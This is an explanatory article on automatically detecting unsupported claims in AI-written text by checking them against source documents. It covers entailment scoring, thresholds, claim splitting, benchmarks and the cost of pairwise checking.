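# Detecting factual errors in long AI-written text by checking it against source documents

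## What it means for a text to be supported by its source

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write from documents they are given. A doctor might ask for a summary of a trial report, or a help desk's software might look up a few pages of a manual and have a model answer a customer's question from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The resulting text usually reads well and mostly agrees with the documents, but it can contain details they don't support, such as a wrong date or an invented cause. Researchers call these details hallucinations. Automatic checkers look for them by comparing the generated text with its source.

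The comparison needs a *source document* (many papers write "grounding document"), a *claim*, which is a statement taken from the generated text and usually one sentence long, and a label. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checkers, defines a checker as a function M(D, c) that returns 1 if the document D supports the claim c and 0 if it does not. Each example in LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark labelled by humans, also consists of a document, a claim and a yes-or-no label.

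A claim is supported only if the source supports every part of it. *MiniCheck* gives the example of an interview transcript in which one speaker says airlines will claim that both weather and labour problems are outside their control. A second speaker accepts this excuse for weather but not for labour. In the generated summary, airlines make this claim about both, "but experts disagree". The second speaker disagrees only about labour, so the summary sentence is unsupported, even though most of it is accurate and a quick reader would accept it.

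*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) gives annotators a test for whether a source supports a statement. They put "According to the source" in front of the statement and ask whether an ordinary listener would affirm the result. They judge the statement by its meaning in context, with its pronouns and time references resolved. This standard is looser than logical proof because it depends on what a reasonable reader would accept.

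### Support and truth

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. *ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the field's usual terms, defining factuality as agreement with what is known about the world and faithfulness as agreement with a specified source. Checking faithfulness requires only that source, while checking factuality means searching for evidence wherever it may be.

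Whether a source supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, publishes a checker called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model). Its example source is one false sentence, "The capital of France is Berlin." The claim that the capital is Paris is true but unsupported by this source, and HHEM scores it at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A summary that said the capital is Berlin would be false but fully supported. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same rule for *FaithBench*, a set of model-written summaries with human labels. They told annotators that a faithful summary may contradict what the annotator knows, as long as the source contains the same mistake.

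A model should be penalised for writing "Paris" when the document gives a different answer, even though "Paris" is correct, because it has replaced the document's contents with something it absorbed in training. The reader asked for the document's contents and can't tell which sentences came from training instead, and the next one that does may be wrong. Errors in the document itself are also a real problem, but finding them takes a different kind of check.

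### Kinds of error

Suppose a trial report contains this passage, invented for illustration:

> The trial enrolled 412 adults with high blood pressure. For twelve weeks one group took 10 mg of the drug daily and the other took 40 mg. Systolic pressure fell by 6 mmHg in the 10 mg group and by 14 mmHg in the 40 mg group. Dizziness affected 3 percent of the 10 mg group and 11 percent of the 40 mg group.

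A model summarizes it:

> In a twelve-week trial of 412 adults with high blood pressure, the 40 mg dose lowered systolic pressure by 14 mmHg, compared with 6 mmHg for the 10 mg dose. Dizziness was less common at the higher dose (3 percent) than at the lower dose (11 percent).

The summary's first sentence is correct, but its second swaps the two arms of the trial. A doctor who read only the summary would conclude that the higher dose works better and is also easier to tolerate, when the trial found a trade-off. Searching the report for the summary's numbers would not reveal the error, because they all appear there.

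Automatic checkers also miss errors of this sort. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their own commercial checker on summaries of full-length news articles and compared it with one of its component models, which checked each whole summary alone. The full system was right on 15 claims that the single model got wrong. In eight of those, it succeeded because it read the summary one sentence at a time and so isolated a single wrong detail. The single model typically missed two sides being swapped, or a wrong time or quantity. AI agents analyzed these errors and no person checked their analysis, so the count is rough, but it is plausible that a single wrong detail is easy to miss when the rest of the summary is correct.

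Swapping the trial arms contradicts the source, but other departures are milder. Bao and colleagues' scheme for classifying departures is still useful, although the models they studied (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and eight others) are now old. Their worst category, "unwanted", has two parts. An *intrinsic* error contradicts the source, as the dizziness sentence does. An *extrinsic* error is a claim that is not in the source, cannot be inferred from it and is not a known fact. "Patients preferred the once-daily tablet" would be an extrinsic error in the trial summary.

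A *benign* addition is also missing from the source, but common knowledge or plain reasoning supports it and a reader would not mind it. "High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke" would be benign in the trial summary. FaithBench gives the example of a source that mentions "President Biden" and a summary that calls him Joe. The last category, *questionable*, covers cases on which sensible people differ, such as whether a train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late was "almost 3 hours" late.

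People differ on these. Bao and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators, most of whom specialized in this problem, with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.749 when the choice was only between faithful summaries and ones with an unwanted error. It fell to 0.679 with "benign" as a third option, and to 0.582 when the third option was "questionable" instead and benign additions counted as faithful. The annotators had already discussed their disagreements by then. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement could be as low as 0.

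The treatment of harmless additions can also change how models rank. When only unwanted errors were counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third of the ten models, with errors in 48 percent of its summaries. When questionable and benign cases were also counted, its rate rose to 83 percent and it dropped to seventh, because it often added true information. Both rates are high because Bao and colleagues picked summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed.

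Most checkers ignore these gradations and return one of two labels. *MiniCheck* merges "contradicted" and "absent" into "unsupported" because outright contradictions are rare in its benchmark. Yin and colleagues keep them apart, using the labels attributable, not attributable and contradicted. For analysis, they further divide errors into 14 types, including the invented mechanism (an explanation of how a policy works that the document never gives) and the value judgment presented as fact. A checker with two labels is simpler to train and score, but it can give both a swapped dose and a remark about strokes the label 0.

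### From entailment to a score and a label

Many checkers build on earlier work on *entailment*, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. Entailment runs one way. "I am in California" entails "I am in the United States", but the reverse fails because the speaker could be in Iowa. The order of a checker's two inputs therefore matters, with the source as the premise and the claim as the statement that should follow from it. A summary can be vaguer than its source without error, but a more specific summary adds information that the source doesn't contain.

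Datasets for training entailment models usually have one label for statements that contradict the premise and another, "neutral", for statements that the premise neither supports nor contradicts. Checkers with two labels combine both into "unsupported". Entailment here means what people would ordinarily infer from a text, even if it doesn't strictly follow. In one of Vectara's examples, the source describes a person on a horse jumping over a broken-down airplane, and HHEM gives a score of 0.90 to the claim that the person is outdoors, although the scene could be inside a hangar.

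The model inside a checker commonly produces a numerical score. Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation*, the documentation for its commercial service, describes a score of 0.95 as a 95 percent likelihood that a summary contains no unsupported content. Claims that score above a *threshold* are labeled supported, and the rest are labeled unsupported. Both Vectara and *MiniCheck* start with a threshold of 0.5.

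The scores that Vectara publishes for the open version of HHEM show why the choice of threshold matters. If the source places someone in California, the claim that they are in the United States is certain, but it scores only 0.65. In another example, the source describes a boy jumping on a skateboard in the middle of a red bridge, and the claim that he skates down the sidewalk on a red bridge scores 0.18. A threshold of 0.5 sorts both claims correctly. At 0.7 the checker would reject the sound inference, and at 0.15 it would accept the claim with the invented sidewalk. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* notes that users can tune the threshold to their own material and recommends exploring this, though the gains it reports are slight.

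Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other, so a measure of quality has to take in both. The *keep rate* is the share of supported claims that a checker accepts. The *catch rate* is the share of unsupported claims that it flags. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = (keep rate + catch rate) / 2

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is misleading here because most claims in generated text are supported. Hobbs and Hinson's news-summary test has 501 supported claims and only 57 unsupported ones. The table gives counts calculated from their published rates. Its first row shows an imaginary checker that accepts every claim. "Reader A" is the single model inside GauntletScore, used alone.

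| Checker | Supported claims accepted (of 501) | Unsupported claims flagged (of 57) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 501 | 0 | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| Reader A | 488 | 21 | 91.2% | 67.1% |
| GauntletScore | 476 | 33 | 91.2% | 76.5% |

The imaginary checker is useless, yet it is right nine times in ten. Reader A and GauntletScore have the same plain accuracy, with each getting 509 of the 558 labels right. But GauntletScore flags twelve more real errors than Reader A and wrongly rejects twelve more sound claims. This difference raises balanced accuracy a lot, because twelve is a fifth of the unsupported claims and only about a fortieth of the supported ones. An editor might not see it as a large gain, since 25 of GauntletScore's 58 flags on this set were false alarms, and Hobbs and Hinson themselves remark that people learn to ignore a checker that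 raises false alarms.

### How often current models make these errors

The best-known running count of hallucinations is Vectara's public leaderboard of language models, which started in 2023. Vectara gives each model more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and instructs it to summarize each one using only the passage and not to infer. HHEM then scores every summary and marks those below 0.5 as hallucinated. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries marked this way, excluding articles it declines to summarize.

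In the table of 22 October 2026, which Hobbs and Hinson cite, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent. Newer models did not reliably have lower rates. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent, lower than all four. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for its older Gemini 2.5 Pro. One possible reason is that stronger models add more background of the kind that Bao and colleagues called benign. The leaderboard's instructions forbid such additions, and a single rate does not distinguish them from errors such as swapped doses.

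These rates are per summary. If a summary has five sentences and errors fall independently, a rate of 12 percent means that about one sentence in forty contains an error. Longer summaries also give a model more chances to make an error, which is one reason Vectara lists average length beside the rate.

A bigger limitation is that Vectara's own checker produced the figures, without a person reviewing each one. The leaderboard uses a commercial version, HHEM-2.3, which Vectara describes as more accurate than the open one. Vectara reports that the open version caught 32 percent of the summaries that contained errors in RAGTruth, a human-labelled collection. Its balanced accuracy was 64 percent, which implies that it accepted about 97 percent of the summaries without errors.

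At those rates, if 10 of 100 summaries contain an error, the checker flags about 3 of the 10 and about 3 of the 90 sound ones. It reports an error rate of 6 percent, and half of its flags are false alarms. If 20 of the 100 contain an error, the reported rate rises only to about 9 percent. A better checker would distort the rate less, but it would still miss some real errors and flag some sound summaries.

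In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) cite the limits of existing detectors as their reason for developing a second measurement method. When a detector makes mistakes on this scale, the difference between rates of 5.6 and 6.5 percent is too small to rank two models. A rate of 19 percent is less likely to be due to false alarms, unless something about that model's style triggers them.

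## Splitting the text and pairing each piece with the source

When a checker evaluates a whole summary at once, it can miss a wrong sentence among correct ones. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the article. An entailment model that processed both texts whole gave a probability of 0.91 that the article entailed the summary. When the model instead compared each summary sentence with each article sentence, its highest score for the last sentence was 0.04. This second method is *pairwise checking*, in which the checker judges each piece of the text separately against each piece of the source.

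### The steps and their formulas

The first step is to split the text into claims. Sentences are an easy unit to use because simple software can find them. Many systems also have a language model break each sentence into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The sentence "In a twelve-week trial of 412 adults with high blood pressure, the 40 mg dose lowered systolic pressure by 14 mmHg" contains at least four: the trial's length, the number of participants, their condition and the effect of the dose.

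Each piece then has to make sense by itself. Nobody can check "He resigned in May" without knowing who "he" is, so a model rewrites it as "The finance minister resigned in May". Researchers call this step decontextualization.

A program also splits the source document into chunks, because small checkers can process only a few hundred words at once and many were trained to recognize entailment using pairs of single sentences. A chunk can be as short as one sentence or as long as several paragraphs.

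The checker now scores every claim against every chunk. Write M(d, c) for the score, between 0 and 1, that it gives claim c against chunk d. Five claims and twenty chunks make a hundred scores and usually a hundred model calls, which is the method's main expense. For each claim, the program keeps the highest score:

support(c) = max over all chunks d of M(d, c)

Most of a document is irrelevant to any given claim, so averaging over chunks would lower the scores of supported claims as well as unsupported ones. When Laban and colleagues averaged over chunks, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1 to 62.8 percent.

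The last step turns the scores of n claims into one result for the whole text. Common rules are:

mean = (support(c₁) + … + support(cₙ)) / n

minimum = the lowest of support(c₁), …, support(cₙ)

share supported = (number of claims whose support exceeds the threshold) / n

Take the blood-pressure trial again, with its report cut into one chunk on enrolment and doses and another on results. A two-sentence summary gets these invented scores:

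| | "The trial enrolled 412 adults with high blood pressure." | "Dizziness was less common at the higher dose." |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk on enrolment and doses | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Chunk on results | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Highest score | 0.97 | 0.08 |

The mean is 0.525, so the summary passes at a threshold of 0.5 even though half of it is false. The minimum is 0.08, so the summary fails. The share supported is one half, which describes the summary but doesn't give a pass-or-fail result. When *MiniCheck* splits a claim into facts, it uses a yes-or-no version of the minimum, counting the claim as supported only if every fact is supported.

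The minimum fits the strict definition of support, but Laban and colleagues got worse results with it (68.8 percent) than with the mean (72.1 percent), probably because one mistake by the checker can decide the verdict when the minimum is used. They also chose a separate threshold for each dataset, so the mean wasn't tied to a threshold of 0.5. In their three-sentence example, the highest scores for the sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Deleting the unsupported sentence raises the mean to 0.985, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject the original and accept the shortened version.

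### From SummaC to current systems

Before SummaC, entailment models were poor at detecting factual errors in summaries. One earlier attempt reached 52 percent accuracy, where guessing gets 50. Laban and colleagues blamed the mismatch between training on sentence pairs and testing on whole documents. They split the source and the summary into sentences without rewording them, scored each summary sentence against every source sentence, kept its highest score, and averaged these across the summary. This method averaged 72.1 percent over six datasets of labelled summaries. A variant with a small trained layer that uses the full distribution of each sentence's scores, instead of only the highest, reached 74.4 percent.

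The trained variant did not generalize well. In *MiniCheck*'s tests on LLM-AggreFact, with the threshold fixed in advance, it scored 62.1 percent and the untrained version scored 67.9 percent. With the threshold tuned for each dataset, the trained variant scored 71.3 percent and the untrained version 70.4 percent.

SummaC's own results also give reason to doubt how much the pairing contributed. With one entailment model, going from whole texts to sentence pairs raised balanced accuracy from 56.4 to 70.3 percent. With another, which had more varied training data, the untrained version of SummaC scored 72.1 percent on both whole texts and sentence pairs. Splitting seems to have made up for a weak model and to have helped less with a better one.

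AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues published in 2023, kept the same two operations but used longer chunks. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the text into sentences, takes each sentence's highest score across the chunks, and averages those scores. A longer chunk can support a sentence that combines two source sentences when neither could support it alone. For the same reason, *MiniCheck* ran SummaC on paragraphs, which improved its accuracy. *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) describes a Russian version with overlapping chunks, so a cut is less likely to separate two sentences that belong together.

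Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split the text more finely instead. They had language models write biographies and found that 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. One label for such a sentence is bound to be too harsh or too kind. They therefore broke each biography into atomic facts and counted how many Wikipedia supported:

FActScore of a text = (number of supported atomic facts) / (number of atomic facts)

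A model's score is the average over its biographies, excluding requests it declined. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58 percent. In the automatic version, a search step finds a few Wikipedia passages for each fact, and a language model reads them together and labels the fact true or false. A fact can therefore draw on two passages at once, and the method takes no maximum over chunks.

Min and colleagues list the formula's assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't conflict with or repeat itself. Equal weighting is the awkward assumption, because a person's birthplace counts as much as a murder conviction and the score depends on how finely the splitter divides the text. A sentence with one error scores 50 percent if split into two facts and 75 percent if split into four. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT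 and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of those 66.

The best automatic versions came within 2 percentage points of the human scores, partly because their mistakes cancelled out. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller model did, but it could still estimate the overall score less accurately, because most of its mistakes were calling unsupported facts supported and so didn't cancel out. A method can therefore rank language models correctly even if its judgments of individual sentences are unreliable.

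*OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore with the same two steps and assumptions. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) argues that a fixed splitting prompt works poorly when claims contain very different numbers of facts, so its method adjusts the splitting as it goes.

For a recent version of the whole procedure, there is HallDetect, which Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, designed to run on a single consumer graphics card. A language model lists the claims. A small entailment model then compares each one with the source cut five ways, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, so that a claim resting on several paragraphs and an error visible against a single sentence both meet a chunk of suitable size. The entailment model gives separate probabilities for entailment,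 E, and contradiction, C, and the score of a claim is

score(c) = max over d of E(d, c) − max over d of C(d, c)

If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole text. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores (the nth root of their product) and flags the text if this is 0.5 or lower. In an example from Oukelmoun and colleagues, a summary says that Mayor Ortiz opposed a rail expansion, but according to the article she had praised it. The claim's highest entailment probability is 0.18 and its highest contradiction probability is 0.86, so it scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68 and HallDetect flags the summary.

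These rules penalize contradictions more than inventions. Suppose a summary contains an invented detail about a subject the article never mentions, with E at 0.06 and C at 0.02, and every other claim scores 0.95. If the summary has three claims, the geometric mean is 0.33 and HallDetect flags it, but if it has ten, the mean is 0.69 and HallDetect doesn't.

### Whether splitting improves the verdicts

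The MiniCheck models were trained on claims containing several facts, and they check each sentence whole. To test whether splitting would improve accuracy, *MiniCheck* used GPT-3.5 to split the claims in LLM-AggreFact into atomic facts, typically two to four per claim, and accepted a claim only if the checker accepted all of its facts. It left one of the benchmark's datasets unchanged because that dataset already consisted of atomic facts. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for the whole benchmark and for its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

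| Checker | Benchmark, claims whole | Benchmark, claims split | CNN/Daily Mail, claims whole | CNN/Daily Mail, claims split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 66.7 | 70.1 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 65.9 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 65.6 |
| SummaC, untrained | 67.9 | 69.1 | 51.1 | 62.4 |

Splitting changed scores very little on average, though it took two to four times as much checking. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points and MiniCheck-FT5 lost 1.4. The changes were larger on some parts of the benchmark. GPT-4 gained 5.6 points on sentences from AI search engines and lost 2.8 on sentences from Wikipedia. The news summaries average 58 words, twice as many as the claims in any other part. On these summaries, splitting raised the scores of SummaC and AlignScore by 11 to 13 points and lowered MiniCheck-FT5's by 4.

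Some of that gain may come from the way the experiment combined scores rather than from the use of atomic facts. SummaC and AlignScore already split a summary into sentences and average the scores, but an average can hide a bad sentence, as in the trial example. The experiment required every fact to pass instead of averaging.

Requiring every fact to pass means rejecting some sound sentences, which helps to explain why splitting can make a good checker worse. Suppose a checker accepts 95 percent of supported facts and makes its mistakes independently. A sound sentence with four facts passes all four tests only 81 percent of the time. If one of the four facts is false and the checker catches 70 percent of false facts, it flags 74 percent of such sentences, a few of them only because it wrongly rejects a true fact. Its balanced accuracy is 78 percent. A checker that reads each sentence whole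 and accepts 95 percent of the sound ones would do as well by catching only 61 percent of the bad ones. So splitting improves the verdicts when whole reading misses many errors. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a checker can miss a contradiction of one part of a claim when there is strong evidence for the other two.

HallDetect's results support its full system but provide little evidence about splitting alone. On QAGS, a set of labelled news summaries, its entailment model caught 52 percent of the summaries with errors when it read article and summary whole. The full system caught between 96 and 100 percent, depending on which language model listed the claims. It also raised many more false alarms, as 36 to 42 percent of the summaries it flagged were sound, against 17 percent for whole reading. Unlike whole reading, the full system used chunks, split the text into claims, and flagged the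 text if it found a single contradiction. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of splitting from that of chunking. They also have not compared HallDetect with MiniCheck.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, came closer to isolating the effect. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the passages in news articles that bore on each one. A language model then judged the rumours, seeing either each smaller claim with its own evidence or the same block of evidence repeated after every smaller claim. Splitting improved the results significantly only with the matched evidence. With the repeated block, it didn't help and often hurt, as it did on two other datasets that had no matched evidence.

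The favourable condition was generous because, in the main comparison, the model also received the correct label for every small claim. When it had to rely on predicted labels, confident mistakes did more damage than labels of "unverified". This matters for pairwise checking, which matches each claim to the chunk with the highest score. If the checker scores the wrong chunk highest, the claim gets the wrong evidence, even if the splitter divided the text well.

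Splitting can also lead a model to reason about side issues. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions were not central to the claim and diverted the model's reasoning.

Splitting a sentence also helps an editor see what to correct. An editor can't tell from a score of 0.2 which part of a long sentence is wrong. A list of the sentence's claims can flag the one about the mayor and show the article's sentence beside it. *MiniCheck* recommends splitting for this purpose but advises against it as a routine step. An editor could get most of the benefit by checking whole sentences first and splitting only the ones that fail.

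### Rewriting claims and finding the evidence

*MiniCheck* also tested rewriting each claim to stand alone. GPT-4 did the rewriting, using the sentences before each claim as context, and changed between 11 and 57 percent of the claims, depending on the dataset. None of the eight checkers improved. As a checker, GPT-4 stayed at 75.3 percent, while MiniCheck-FT5 fell from 74.7 to 74.1. This is probably because the benchmark pairs every claim with a relevant document, so a model can guess who "he" is if, for example, the document is about one senator.

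A search engine that receives "he resigned in May" has no way to identify who resigned. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of rewriting when the evidence still has to be found. It checked, for 1,444 citations in research papers, whether the cited paper supports what the citing sentence attributes to it. Before the search of the cited paper, GPT-5-mini removed whatever that paper was not cited to support, made "The study" the subject of the sentence, and joined the remaining statements with "and", so the sentence was rewritten but not split.

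GPT-5-mini found 50 percent of the sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence when it searched with the original claim, and 64 percent when it searched with the rewritten one. The smaller models that gave the verdicts improved from 0.44 to 0.55 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the precision and completeness of a classifier's labels. He et al. also varied the claim and the evidence independently, and the evidence mattered far more. For the large language models they tested, reading the rewritten claim instead of the original when giving a verdict made no significant difference, which agrees with what *MiniCheck* found two years earlier. The improvement in F1 is consistent with this finding because the rewriting helped the search.

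The claim itself is not always the best search query. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks answers against the web using a model trained to write a search query alongside each claim. Searching with the claims instead lowered F1 by 4.8 points.

This suggests using the pieces to find evidence, then judging that evidence against the whole sentence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) takes a similar approach. It breaks a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and retrieves passages for each part. It then scores those passages against the full claim, because aggressive splitting removes context needed for the verdict.

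### Faults that enter at extraction

A better checker can't fix a claim that lost its meaning when it was extracted from the text. Xu and colleagues found that their verifying model agreed with human labels on 91 percent of a small sample of 93 claims, and they conclude that the weak point is earlier in the process. When they had a language model extract claims and then grade them, it rated only 62 percent of the first drafts as able to stand alone.

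Language models tend to correct apparent errors when they extract claims. Given "The capital of France is Berlin", a model may write "Paris", which removes the error before it can be checked. HallDetect therefore instructs the model to copy claims exactly, even implausible or contradictory ones. But a claim copied exactly may not make sense on its own, because it can contain a pronoun without the name it refers to. Oukelmoun and colleagues name this as their main bottleneck, since it leads the entailment model to report contradictions that aren't there.

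Other claims are never extracted, so they are never checked. HallDetect extracts at most ten claims from a text, while the biographies in FActScore contained 26 to 41 facts on average, so most of such a biography would go unchecked. A score based on the share of extracted claims that are supported doesn't reflect these omissions, and it rises when the extractor misses a false fact. The extractor can also fail to split a claim that has several parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports in its error analysis that the checker tended to accept such claims when the evidence supported only some of the parts.

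Dropping a small word can make the checker flag a correct sentence or miss an error. Suppose a summary says "The drug may prevent strokes" and the extractor writes "The drug prevents strokes". The checker will reject a claim the summary never made. If the summary says "Only the 40 mg dose lowered blood pressure" when both doses did, the summary is wrong. But if the extractor drops "only", the claim becomes true and the checker accepts it.

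Xu and colleagues screen their training data for faults of this kind by asking a language model whether each extracted claim follows from the text and whether the claims together cover all of it. The first question should catch the missing "may", because "may prevent" doesn't entail "prevents". It can't catch the missing "only", because the claim without "only" follows from the claim with it. The second question could catch that, but only if the model notices that one word is missing.

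## What checking costs in model calls, and how the cost is cut

The number of model calls in pairwise checking is a product:

calls = atomic facts × chunks

Checking even a short text takes many model calls. *MiniCheck* counts 130 to 205 checks for each of FActScore's biographies, which are only 110 to 150 words long, because each has 26 to 41 atomic facts to compare with five documents. FActScore itself needs fewer calls because it reads the passages for each fact together.

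Long answers usually contain hundreds of facts, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). Systems that search the web for evidence may take five steps for each fact: rewriting it, checking its relevance, writing a query, searching and giving a verdict.

### Calls and tokens

Suppose a text has 40 sentences with three facts each, for a total of 120 facts of about 20 tokens each. A program splits the 10,000-token source into 20 chunks of 500 tokens. The table compares four ways to check the text, counting only the tokens in the facts and the source.

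| Method | Calls | Tokens per call | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact with each chunk | 2,400 | 520 | 1,248,000 |
| Each fact with the whole source | 120 | 10,020 | 1,202,400 |
| Each fact with its three likeliest chunks, one at a time | 360 | 520 | 187,200 |
| All facts and the whole source together | 1 | 12,400 | 12,400 |

The first method makes twenty times as many calls as the second but uses almost the same number of tokens. In both, the model reads the entire source once for every fact, or 120 times. For F facts of f tokens each, and a source of L tokens in K chunks, the totals are

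each fact with each chunk: F × L + F × K × f

each fact with the whole source: F × L + F × f

The shared term F × L is 1.2 million here, and the other terms are small. Splitting the source into chunks therefore saves almost no tokens. To save tokens, a checker has to skip some of the chunks or check many facts in one reading of the source.

Companies that sell access to large models mostly charge by the token, so the first two methods would cost about the same if each call didn't also repeat the checker's instructions. Instructions of 200 tokens would add 480,000 tokens to the first method but only 24,000 to the second. Each call also takes time, although a program can run many at once, up to the provider's limit.

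Prompt caching lets a system check many facts against the same source without processing the source again each time. When a model reads a prompt, it computes a set of internal values for each token, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. The system can store these values and, if the next prompt begins with the same 10,000 tokens, load them and compute values only for the new tokens. The source must therefore come first in the prompt and the fact last.

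Suppose a provider charges a tenth of its normal price for stored tokens. If the checker compares each fact with the whole source, the provider bills 10,020 tokens for the first call and the equivalent of 1,020 for each of the other 119. The total is about 131,000 instead of 1.2 million, which is less than the three-chunk method costs without caching. Since every call includes the whole source, the checker also never misses evidence through a failed search. But it still makes 120 calls, and in each one the model has to find the relevant sentence in a long document.

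### Prices in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, *MiniCheck* reported the cost of checking the 13,000 claims in its benchmark. Checking them with GPT-4 cost $107 when each claim was checked whole and $212 when its atomic facts were checked separately, with almost no gain in accuracy. Checking them with the small model MiniCheck-FT5 cost $0.24, for 18 minutes on a graphics card rented at $0.80 an hour. That figure assumes the card is always busy, and keeping one running all day for occasional checks costs about $19.

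Asking a leading model costs about as much now as it did in 2024. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $8.93 per thousand claims, while the 2024 figure for GPT-4 works out at $8.23. The paper compares Astra with Jev, a *decision model* from the company TypeSafe. A decision model chooses from a fixed list of answers and gives a probability for its choice, but writes no text. Jev cost less than 5 cents per thousand claims, and Astra cost 187 times as much. These are list prices without caching, so Astra would cost less per claim for someone checking many claims against one cached document.

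The figures from do Rosario and Atef imply that Astra costs about $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and that Jev costs about 4 cents per million read. With Astra, reading the tokens in the earlier table would cost about $12.50, $12.00, $1.90 and $0.12 for the four methods in order. Writing the 40-sentence text would cost about 16 cents if Astra read the source once and wrote 1,200 tokens, so checking each fact against the whole source would cost about 75 times as much as writing the text. According to LLM-AggreFact's leaderboard page in 2024, checking a response with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as producing it.

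With Jev, all 2,400 comparisons would cost less than 10 cents, which is cheaper than a single call to Astra that covers the whole text. If Jev is accurate enough, cost is no longer the main reason to limit how much the model reads.

### Checking only the likeliest chunks

The usual way to skip chunks is to rank them first. An embedding model turns each chunk and each fact into a list of numbers, and a program picks the chunks whose numbers are closest to the fact's. This step takes little compute because the embedding model reads each chunk and fact only once. In the example, checking three chunks per fact instead of twenty saves 85 percent of the tokens.

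If the three chunks don't include the evidence for a supported fact, even the best checker will reject it. If the search finds the evidence for only 90 percent of supported facts, the keep rate can't exceed about 90 percent. Some claims also depend on the whole document. For example, three chunks can't establish that "the report gives no results for patients over 75". The checker may also never receive a correction on the last page if an earlier passage matches the claim more closely.

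A model that receives the whole of a very long source can still check claims poorly, as *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) shows. One of the paper's datasets has claims from summaries of 22 novels, which average 118,000 tokens each. The other has claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. When GPT-4o read the 15 chunks most similar to each claim, its balanced accuracy was 76.5 percent for the novels and 74.0 percent for the news. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the whole source, scored 60.8 and 57.6 percent. GPT-4.1 Mini, which also received the whole novels, caught only 18 percent of the unsupported claims about them.

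The comparison is somewhat biased towards retrieval. The retrieval test used a different model from the whole-source tests, and its setting of 15 chunks was the best of several tried on the same claims. All three models are also old. Still, a model may not use evidence in its input, and paying for an extra 100,000 tokens can lead to a worse verdict.

### Narrowing the evidence through earlier drafts

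A program may summarize a novel by having a model summarize each chunk, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary is left. Metropolitansky and Larson designed their checker, VeriTrail, for multi-step processes like this, one of which produced more than 100,000 intermediate texts. VeriTrail needs a record of which texts the model used to write each of the others, and it works backwards from the finished text.

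For each claim, VeriTrail first takes the texts used directly to produce the final text and numbers their sentences. A language model picks the numbers of the sentences relevant to the claim, and the program discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the evidence can't include invented quotations. The model then classifies the claim as fully supported by the evidence or not. If it is, the next round examines only the inputs of the texts that supplied the evidence. The rounds continue until they reach the original source.

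Microsoft's blog post on VeriTrail gives the example of a claim that legislators have tried to address the high cost of diabetes supplies in the United States. The final answer drew on two intermediate answers, one of which mentions a North Carolina bill to cap insulin prices. VeriTrail traces this sentence back through two more layers to a quotation in one chunk of a news article, and reads no other part of the original articles for this claim. Narrowing the search this way saves the most near the source, where the texts are longest.

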